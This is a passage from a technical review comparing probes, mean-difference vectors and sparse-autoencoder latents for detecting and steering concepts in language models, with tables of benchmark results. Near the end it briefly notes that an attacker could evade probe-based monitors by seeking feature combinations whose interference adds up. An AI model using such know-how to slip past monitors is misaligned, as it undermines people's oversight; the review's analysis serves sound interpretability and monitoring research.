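| SAE latent, chosen by AUROC on the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The mean difference had the highest average AUROC, although its lead over the probe and ReFT-r1 was not statistically significant. Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. The latents that matched the descriptions did poorly at both detection and steering.

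Much of the detection gap came from the labels rather than the dictionary. When Wu and colleagues chose the latent with the highest AUROC on the training texts, the average AUROC on the test texts rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that the automatic descriptions lean towards individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering, where the score fell slightly from 0.165 to 0.157.

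The test also gave the supervised methods an advantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones, so any difference in style between the two models helps predict the label. A mean difference trained on these texts probably includes some of that difference, while a latent chosen by its description could not have learned it from them. The word-count classifier reached 0.914 without activations, which Wu and colleagues attribute to statistical biases in text written by language models. The hard negatives only partly correct for this.

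The steering results are consistent with the earlier comparisons, since the mean difference scored 2.4 times as high as the probe weights on steering but detected concepts equally well. Its lead over the described latents was smaller, with a win rate of 58.7% across concepts, counting ties as half a win.

ReFT-r1 shows that one vector can be good at both detection and steering. During training, the method reads the activations along a vector r, then adds r to them with a strength based on the highest readings. It adjusts r to make the positive texts more probable under the edited model. The trained vector detected concepts as well as a probe and scored more than twice as high as the mean difference at steering. Training through the later layers gives r information that Δμ and w don't have. But this was not enough by itself, since another vector that Wu and colleagues trained to make the positive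 texts more probable, without the readings, scored only 0.026 at steering.

### Latents that read and latents that write

A latent can activate on a concept without making the model produce text about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure these two properties separately. Like Liu and Deng, they use the unembedding matrix to find the tokens that d_i promotes. The top 20 form a list L that describes the latent's effect on the output.

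The input score measures whether the latent also responds to those tokens. The researchers collect 20 to 100 texts that activate the latent strongly and find the token with the highest activation in each. The input score is the share of these tokens that are in L.

The output score measures whether amplifying the latent makes the model produce those tokens. The researchers run the model on "In my experience," and raise the latent by ten times the largest latent value there. They then find the best-ranked token from L in the next-token distribution. With r for its rank, p for its probability and |V| for the size of the vocabulary,

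P = (1 − r/|V|) p

The output score is P with the intervention minus P without it. Gemma-2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the bracketed term is above 0.996 for any token ranked in the top 1,000, and the score is nearly the same as the probability. The encoder vector has almost no effect on the score, because the intervention adds a multiple of d_i regardless of what the latent normally responds to.

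Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random latents in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and 9B. Few latents scored high on both. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low.

For example, a layer 8 latent in Gemma-2-2B has "primary" and its variants at the top of L. It responds to the word "primary" (input score 0.82), but its output score is 0.000005. Strong steering with it produced "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". This is plausibly because the latent encodes the current word, which later layers use to predict the next one. By contrast, a layer 22 latent with "hair" at the top of L has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

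The first example also shows a limit of the output score. Amplifying that latent strongly affected the text, but the score counts only the 20 tokens in L, which apparently did not include "school". A latent that consistently affects other words therefore looks ineffective. Both scores also assume that a short list of tokens can describe the latent, which may explain why they are low in the middle layers.

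### How much does better selection improve steering?

Removing the roughly 60% of latents with output scores below 0.01 raised generation success, the number of tokens from L in each 20-token continuation, by about 0.4. Generation success averaged 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Random subsets of the same size brought no significant improvement. Part of the gain comes from using the same list L to calculate both the output score and generation success.

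AxBench is a better test because its judge does not use L to score outputs. Arad and colleagues reran its steering test on Gemma-2-9B, and the table compares their scores with the originals.

| Steering vector | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All latents, rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.001, rerun | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01, rerun | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1, rerun | 0.546 | 0.470 |
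| All latents, original | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Mean difference, original | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, original | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement over the original scores. But in their own rerun, the strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the improvement comes from differences between the two experiments, since even the unfiltered latents scored much higher in the rerun.

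The rerun used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and possibly different instructions. It also averaged each of the three ratings over a concept's responses before taking the harmonic mean, whereas the original took the harmonic mean for each response and then averaged. Averaging first can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose two responses are rated 2 on everything, except that one is rated 0 for the concept. The original method gives them harmonic means of 2 and 0, which average to 1. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 2 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.5. The researchers did not rerun the mean difference or ReFT-r1, so the table doesn't show that latents beat either of them under equal conditions.

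Filtering out a latent also drops its concept from the average, while the supervised scores still cover all 500 concepts. The result shows that the output score can identify latents that steer well, but this doesn't help someone whose concept has only a low-scoring latent.

Jørgensen and Hansen's results have a similar limitation. They kept tags with at least 50 posts and latents with an output score above 0.001, selected the 50 best pairs of tag and latent, and tuned the steering strength for each pair. On AxBench's ratings, these latents came close to the published score for LoRA but remained behind prompting. However, they were tested on the tags that the dictionary matched best, whereas AxBench used a sample of descriptions as its concepts.

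They report that latents chosen only for how well they matched a tag, without the output-score filter, were surprisingly effective at producing that topic. This qualifies the claim that how well a latent detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers. Their method measures how often a latent is active across a whole post, so it may favour latents for topics over latents that mark a single word.

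Other selection methods based on outputs also improve steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected latents by Δ Token Confidence, which measures how amplifying a latent changes the model's next-token prediction. This raised steering scores in all three models tested, with the largest relative gain in the smallest, Gemma-2-2B.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language-model agent to describe separately what activates a latent and what the latent promotes. For example, a latent could respond to "cat" and "kitten" but promote "cute" and "lovely". Among latents from five layers of Gemma-2-2B that had reliable descriptions at both ends, 70.7% had different meanings at the input and the output. Language models made most of these judgements, so the exact percentage is uncertain. On AxBench, latents chosen by the agent also steered better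 than latents filtered by output score.

Making latents better detectors doesn't necessarily make them easier to describe. Naihin and Stambler's cosine-based encoder improved detection by single latents, but a language model's descriptions predicted the latents' behaviour about equally well with both encoders, scoring 19% to 21%.

### Latents close to the probing direction

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, trained linear probes on the same activations they used to rank latents, then computed the cosine between the probe and each selected latent's decoder vector. For sentiment in Gemma-2-2B, the cosine fell roughly exponentially with rank, and the latents closest to the probe ranked near the top under all four ranking methods.

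Several low-ranked latents also lay close to the probe. The researchers attribute this to splitting, in which part of a concept may be in a latent that ranks low because it is rarely active, even though its vector points in a similar direction. They therefore add the nearest neighbours of the top-ranked latents to the steering vector, with less weight for more distant ones.

This steering vector is a weighted sum of decoder vectors and is closely related to the mean difference, Δμ. As the section on sample size showed, Δμ is also a sum over features. When the features are an SAE's latents, Δμ also includes the difference in average reconstruction error between the classes. Keeping only the latents that differ most between the classes removes this error and the many small terms. The table gives the percentage of successful outputs on three tasks: knowledge conflicts (where the prompt contradicts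 what the model has learned), sentiment, and detoxification.

| Steering vector | Llama-2-7B: conflicts | Sentiment | Detoxification | Gemma-2-2B: conflicts | Sentiment | Detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 38.2 | 62.8 | 41.1 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Mean difference | 63.6 | 45.0 | 67.9 | 60.3 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
| Probe weights | 65.4 | 47.6 | 71.4 | 42.4 | 44.8 | 63.5 |
| Latents with the largest differences | 68.5 | 59.7 | 80.8 | 58.5 | 46.9 | 73.8 |
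| The same, plus neighbours | 68.6 | 62.7 | 85.3 | 59.7 | 47.5 | 73.8 |

The sum of latents beat the mean difference in five of the six cases, by up to 15 points, which is good evidence that several decoder vectors together can steer well where a single one would not. The probe weights also beat the mean difference in four cases, including all three in Llama, which goes against most of the earlier comparisons. However, the table doesn't compare the vectors at equal side effect, and the sum of latents scored lower on fluency than the mean difference on Llama's sentiment task.

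The neighbours added little in Gemma, and their meanings only partly support the explanation. In the detoxification examples, a latent for anger had neighbours for profanity and negative emotion, with cosines of about 0.2. Some pairs of latents with apparently unrelated descriptions had higher cosines, such as medical test results and punctuation (0.44). Either the automatic descriptions are wrong, or decoder vectors can be similar for reasons other than meaning.

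### Measured cosines for each pair of vectors

The table collects the cosines reported here and in earlier sections. They come from different models, layers and concepts.

| Vectors | Cosine | Where measured |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and Δμ | 0.99 | sentiment in GPT-2 small (Tigges and colleagues) |
| Probe and Δμ | 0.25 to 0.46 | directions near the best probe, two concepts in three models (Sadeghi and Becker) |
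| Probe and Δμ | 0.07 (average absolute value) | which of two instructions a model follows (*How Language Models Choose Sides*) |
| e_i and d_i | 0.57 | embeddings of machine learning abstracts (O'Neill and colleagues) |
| e_i and d_i | about 0.8, and 0.55 in early layers | Gemma-2-9B (Liu and Deng) |
| d_i and probe | highest for top-ranked latents, then falling roughly exponentially | sentiment in Gemma-2-2B (Liu, Wang and Zou) |

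The rows for e_i and d_i give averages over a dictionary's latents, not values for one labelled concept. None of these studies measured all the vectors for the same concept in the same model, and none compared an encoder vector with a probe. AxBench had a probe, a mean difference and a latent for each of 500 concepts at four layers, which would allow this comparison, but it reports how well the vectors work and not the angles between them.

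## Which of these vectors is the feature?

Researchers disagree about what a feature is, so measuring the cosines between these vectors can't settle which one is the feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function that assigns a number to every text, for example 1 to texts about dogs and 0 to all others. Such a function exists whether or not any network represents it, whereas most researchers use "feature" to mean something inside the network.

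### What researchers mean by the feature

On the generative view, the feature is the vector that the network adds to an activation when the concept is present. Most SAE research takes this view, and so do Marks and Tegmark in their search for a truth direction. Δμ and d_i both estimate this vector. The strongest argument for this view is that Δμ doesn't change when an unrelated feature becomes more variable, whereas the best probe does. Some networks have such vectors by construction, such as the language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which learns one vector per concept during training and uses these vectors to form its predictions. According to the paper, directions extracted from ordinary models are only estimates that vary with the extraction method.

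On the readout view, the feature is a function that later layers could apply to the activation to recover the concept, and w and e_i estimate it. Anyone who takes high probe accuracy as proof that a model represents a concept relies on this view. The argument for this view is that a component of the activation can't affect the output unless something later in the network reads it.

Researchers who hold the interventional view define the feature as whatever changes the model's behaviour in the expected way when altered. A probe can pick up a property that merely accompanies the concept, and only an experiment on the model shows whether the model uses that property. *Pretty Linear Liars* takes this view, judging probes against a direction trained on the outcomes of interventions.

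Garg and colleagues argue that each feature has two vectors, a representation vector that the network adds and a probe vector that recovers the feature's value. They think this clears up the confusion about whether an SAE's encoder or decoder weights are the "true" feature vectors. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes several interpretability methods in the same form, with an encoder that turns an activation into feature values and a decoder that turns edited values back into an activation. LEACE also uses two vectors, one to measure a concept and one to remove it.

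Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) in effect argue for a pluralist view in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. A probe estimates how well a concept can be decoded, which is different from the effect of changing it, and they want researchers to state which quantity they mean. What researchers can discover also depends on how they can interact with the system. For example, a magnetised iron filing and an unmagnetised one look and weigh the same, but they respond differently to a magnet.

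### Is the best probe also the best steering vector?

Commenters on *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a forum post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, disagreed about this. One recommended testing a candidate feature by intervening on it, but warned that the best vector for probing is not the best vector for steering. Another objected that if the network represents a feature by the direction v, the best probe must also be v, because no other vector of the same length has a larger dot product with v.

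That is true of the dot product, but a probe also has to filter out everything else in the activation. Take the two feature vectors from the section on encoders and decoders, v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0.5, 0.87). A readout along v_1 gives the value of feature 1 plus half the value of feature 2. The readout that recovers feature 1 exactly is (1, −0.58), which is orthogonal to v_2.

The commenter who made the original claim defended it with the roles reversed, taking v_1 as the best probe and the vector orthogonal to v_2 as the most precise steering vector. But that orthogonal vector, (1, −0.58), equals 1.33v_1 − 0.67v_2, so adding it raises feature 1 by 1.33 and lowers feature 2 by 0.67. Adding v_1 changes only feature 1. The commenter later noticed that the optimal probe is the orthogonal vector and wondered whether the point still stood. It does, with v_1 as the steering vector and (1, −0.58)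 as the probe.

The same commenter then suggested describing activations by a set of readout directions instead of as sums of feature vectors, which changes the answer. Suppose that later layers use (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87) as readouts. Adding (1, 0) now raises the reading along (0.5, 0.87) by 0.5, while adding (1, −0.58) leaves that reading unchanged. The roles the commenter assigned are therefore correct if the given vectors are readouts and wrong if they are displacements. I suspect that in much of the disagreement between the generative and readout views, each side takes a different set of vectors as given and derives the other.

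A third reader linked the dispute to the "predict/control discrepancy" that Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe. They give a reason for the discrepancy that doesn't depend on overlapping features. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous token to the current one:

t_i' = t_i + A t_{i−1}

where A is an orthogonal matrix far from the identity. If v marks toxic content before this layer, then after it v means that the current token is toxic and Av means that the previous one was. A probe trained on many tokens might use v + Av. A probe trained only on a harmless final word might use Av. The best steering vector could be c_1 v + c_2 Av with unequal weights, because later layers may respond more strongly to the current token. Wattenberg and Viégas offer this as a plausibility argument, not a measurement. If it holds in real models,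 a concept can have several vectors at the same layer, which is awkward for every view that expects one vector, or one pair, per concept.

### How many features can a layer hold?

Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature vectors:

h = Σ z_j a_j

where z_j is the value of feature j and a_j its representation vector. Linear accessibility means that every feature also has a probe vector b_i for which b_i^T h is within a tolerance ε of z_i. The probe returns

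b_i^T h = Σ z_j b_i^T a_j

so b_i^T a_i has to be close to 1 and b_i^T a_j close to 0 for every other feature j. Nothing in this condition requires a_i and a_j to be orthogonal to each other.

Suppose there are m features, at most k of which are active in any text. The table gives the number of dimensions d, up to constant factors that depend on the tolerance.

| How one recovers the features | For which inputs | Dimensions |
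|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear method | every combination of k features | k log(m/k) suffice |
| Linear probes | every combination of k features | k² log m suffice, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary |
| Linear probes | a typical input | k log m suffice |

The nonlinear result comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Garg and colleagues proved the bounds for linear probes on every combination, and showed that the lower bound still holds when the probes have an added threshold and ReLU. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) proved the result for typical inputs, assuming randomly placed feature vectors.

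The difference between k² and k comes from how interference adds up. Two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions have a dot product of about 1/√d in size. In the worst case, the interference from all k active features has the same sign and adds up to k/√d in a probe's reading. Keeping this below ε takes about k²/ε² dimensions. On a typical input, the signs differ and the interference partly cancels. The total is then about √k/√d, and keeping it below ε takes only about k/ε² dimensions. In all three rows, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

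In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimate that with a million concepts and 100 active at once, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions. These estimates are rough because they assume the unknown constants equal 1.

Without noise, Vompa's bound for k active features in d dimensions is d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ), where δ is the probability that any reading is off by more than ε. For a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, 100 active features need about 15,300 dimensions, and 4,096 dimensions are enough for 26. The bound is conservative, but it suggests that the better scaling doesn't by itself make all the features accessible.

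It is much easier for one probe to be right than for a million probes to all be right at once. With 100 active features of strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the interference in one reading has a standard deviation of about 0.16. A given probe is off by more than 0.5 on roughly one text in 700, but about 1,400 of the million probes are off by that much on any one text. High accuracy for the few concepts that researchers have labelled is therefore weak evidence that a layer's features are linearly accessible as a whole. If they aren't, the generative view can describe features that the readout view misses.

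Garg and colleagues also show how little the angle between the two vectors of a pair reveals. Start from nearly orthogonal vectors c_i, a* and b*, all of length 1, and set

a_i = c_i + λa* and b_i = c_i + λb*

With λ = 3, the cosine between a feature's probe vector and its representation vector is about 0.1, and the cosine between the representation vectors of two different features is about 0.9. Given enough dimensions, the probes still recover every feature, because the large component that all the representation vectors share does not affect their output. This requires long vectors, because if both kinds have length close to 1, an accurate probe vector has to point almost the same way as its representation vector.

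Any labelled dataset yields a probe w and a mean difference Δμ related by Σ_h w ∝ Δμ. This follows from algebra regardless of how the model works, so finding such a pair is not evidence for the paired view. A later layer that reads along something close to b_i would be evidence for the view, and several later components reading the same concept along quite different directions would be evidence against it.

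### An accurate readout that the model may not use

In the two-channel example, the best probe w = (1, 2) gives most of its weight to a channel that contains no class information. On the generative view, that channel is not part of the feature, since Δμ = (3, 0). On the readout view, the weight is correct because it cancels noise. But if the noise in the two channels became uncorrelated, the best readout would become (1, 0), even though the concept would still change the activation in the same way.

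A defender of the readout view can answer that later layers receive the same noise and would benefit from the same weight. One can test this by examining the later layers' weights or gradients. If no later layer responds to the second channel, the probe describes something a layer could compute but none does.

Untrained networks are a harder problem for this view. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two numbers through a fixed random map and then through a small ReLU network. Even when the network's weights were random, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly once the network had about 100 hidden units. They therefore also predicted the activations from the two numbers and measured how much of the variance this explained. With 1,024 units, the share was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for a trained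 one, and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights. The linear probe was nearly perfect on all three.

Six pretrained vision models fell between the random network and an ideal linear one. This backward test works better for small, complete sets of factors than for single concepts in a language model, where thousands of features share the variance and each can explain only a little of it.

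Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, report a similar gap in the language model Gemma-2-2B. They asked it questions about real and invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated real from invented entities with an AUROC of 1.000. The mean difference also separated them perfectly, but steering with it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

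Their main measurement is less convincing. They built a detection direction and a refusal direction from the unembedding vectors of short word lists and found a cosine of 0.12 between them, with values from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. But the lists share three words. "I" has a positive sign in both directions and "The" has a negative sign in both, while "It" has opposite signs in the two. If all the token vectors were orthogonal and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The similar values across models may therefore reflect the word lists more than the models.

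Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine doesn't predict whether a behaviour is steerable. They also found that turning the detection direction by 15° towards the refusal direction raised refusals on plausible-sounding fakes from 13% to 60%, even though the new direction had a cosine of 0.97 with the original.

### Steering with a vector that is not the feature

The interventional view doesn't pick out a single vector, since quite different vectors can steer about equally well, as described in the section on steering. Testing more behaviours and side effects shrinks the set of equivalent steering vectors, though perhaps never to one. Probes have a similar problem, because adding to w any vector along which the activations never vary shifts every score by the same amount, so the data can't completely determine w.

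Steering can also produce activations that no prompt could, as *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) argues. If so, successful steering shows how the model responds to an unnatural activation, which may differ from how it handles the concept in ordinary text.

How well a probe vector appears to steer also depends on how success is measured. *RAPTOR* (2026) steers with the weights of penalised probes and reports near-perfect control on every dataset, but it measures control by the probe's own output. Adding αw raises the probe's score by α‖w‖², so a large enough α always succeeds. This result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that probe vectors steer badly. The paper's better evidence is a separate test on sentiment, in which its vectors changed the text more than those of a competing method at comparable quality.

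One commenter on the Apollo post suggested that steering or projecting out a feature is more or less enough to tell whether the model uses it. The reply was that nobody knows in advance how the model should ideally behave after such an edit, and that a vector close to the model's own feature would pass the same test. The reply seems right to me, although it sets a stricter standard than most applications need.

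### A dictionary that describes the data

The post mainly argues against relying on the generative view when one looks only at activations. It distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe their statistics, from features of the model, which its computations use. Suppose every input (x, y) lies on a complicated curve, but the network treats x and y as unrelated. An SAE may still find latents for segments of the curve, and they would look meaningful.

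In another of the post's examples, later layers read colour and shape separately, and the inputs are red and blue squares and circles. An SAE with four latents can learn "red square", "blue circle" and so on, so that each input activates one latent instead of the two it would activate if colour and shape had separate latents. As with feature absorption, the sparsity penalty favours the combined latents, although no later layer uses them.

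This is a special case of an older problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that if h = Wz, then h = (WM)(M^-1 z) for any invertible matrix M, so a different dictionary with different feature values fits the activations equally well. Sparsity is a rule for choosing among these dictionaries, but nothing guarantees that the network follows it. They also found that SAEs can miss the right dictionary even when one exists. In simulations with known feature vectors, the learned decoder vectors pointed in substantially wrong directions. Replacing the encoder with a better inference method didn't help, but the same method recovered the features almost perfectly when given the true dictionary.

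These failures are stronger evidence against d_i as an estimate than against the generative view. The generative view would be hard to defend if a concept shifted the activation in a different direction in each context. This may happen for some of the behaviours where Braun and colleagues found little agreement between individual activation differences.

Some commenters thought the post's title was too strong. One argued that an SAE is still useful if it finds the right underlying features but breaks them down differently from the model. One of the post's authors replied that individual neurons also contain all the model's features in a different breakdown. The commenter agreed this was a fair point but said an SAE can at least reveal that the model represents red and square, which is much harder to learn from the neurons. In another example, ten neurons together approximate x², and only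 one combination of them affects the output. PCA or an SAE on the neurons would probably miss that combination, but a commenter pointed out that the gradient of the output is a multiple of it. The information needed to find the combination is in the later layers, and the gradient is one way to get it.

A pluralist can accept all of these cases, which is a weakness of the position because it is hard to say what would refute it. There would be little reason to hold it if one vector regularly did every job. Galeone and colleagues found one that both detected and steered a behavior. The difference between two unembedding vectors detected whether Gemma would wrap its JSON output in code markers, and adding it stopped the model from doing so on all 32 test questions. Even in this case, a direction computed from the activations was nearly orthogonal to that vector.

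### Choosing a vector for a task

For monitoring, the natural choice is a probe vector w trained on plenty of varied text. Δμ is safer when the monitored text differs in kind from the training set. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that a probe can be perfect on its training distribution and still fail on new combinations of familiar features. The worst case is a monitor that people try to evade, because an attacker can look for exactly the combinations whose interference adds up. For such monitors, the k² bound may be more relevant than the bound for typical inputs.

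For steering, Δμ is a good default when computed on the kind of text to be steered. Vectors trained through the later layers can do better, but they need good measures of behaviour and side effects. It also helps to check whether the concept can be steered at all. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores how well a concept aligns with the model's output projection at each layer. For "continent", the peak score was 0.70, and steering raised the target probability by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For concepts involving odd and even numbers, scores were below 0.05, and steering typically changed the target probability by less than 0.01.

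For erasure, the natural choice is the pair LEACE uses, w and Δμ. Projecting out a decoder vector erases the labelled concept linearly only if that vector is parallel to Δμ.

Which vector to use for explanation depends on the question. The texts that activate a latent depend on e_i, and d_i shows what the latent adds. A probe's scores can explain which texts it flags, but its individual weights are a poor guide to where the concept lies, as the empty channel shows. Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate the limits of each claim. An accurate probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, and a successful intervention shows that changing the layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. Neither is enough to call a vector the model's refusal mechanism.
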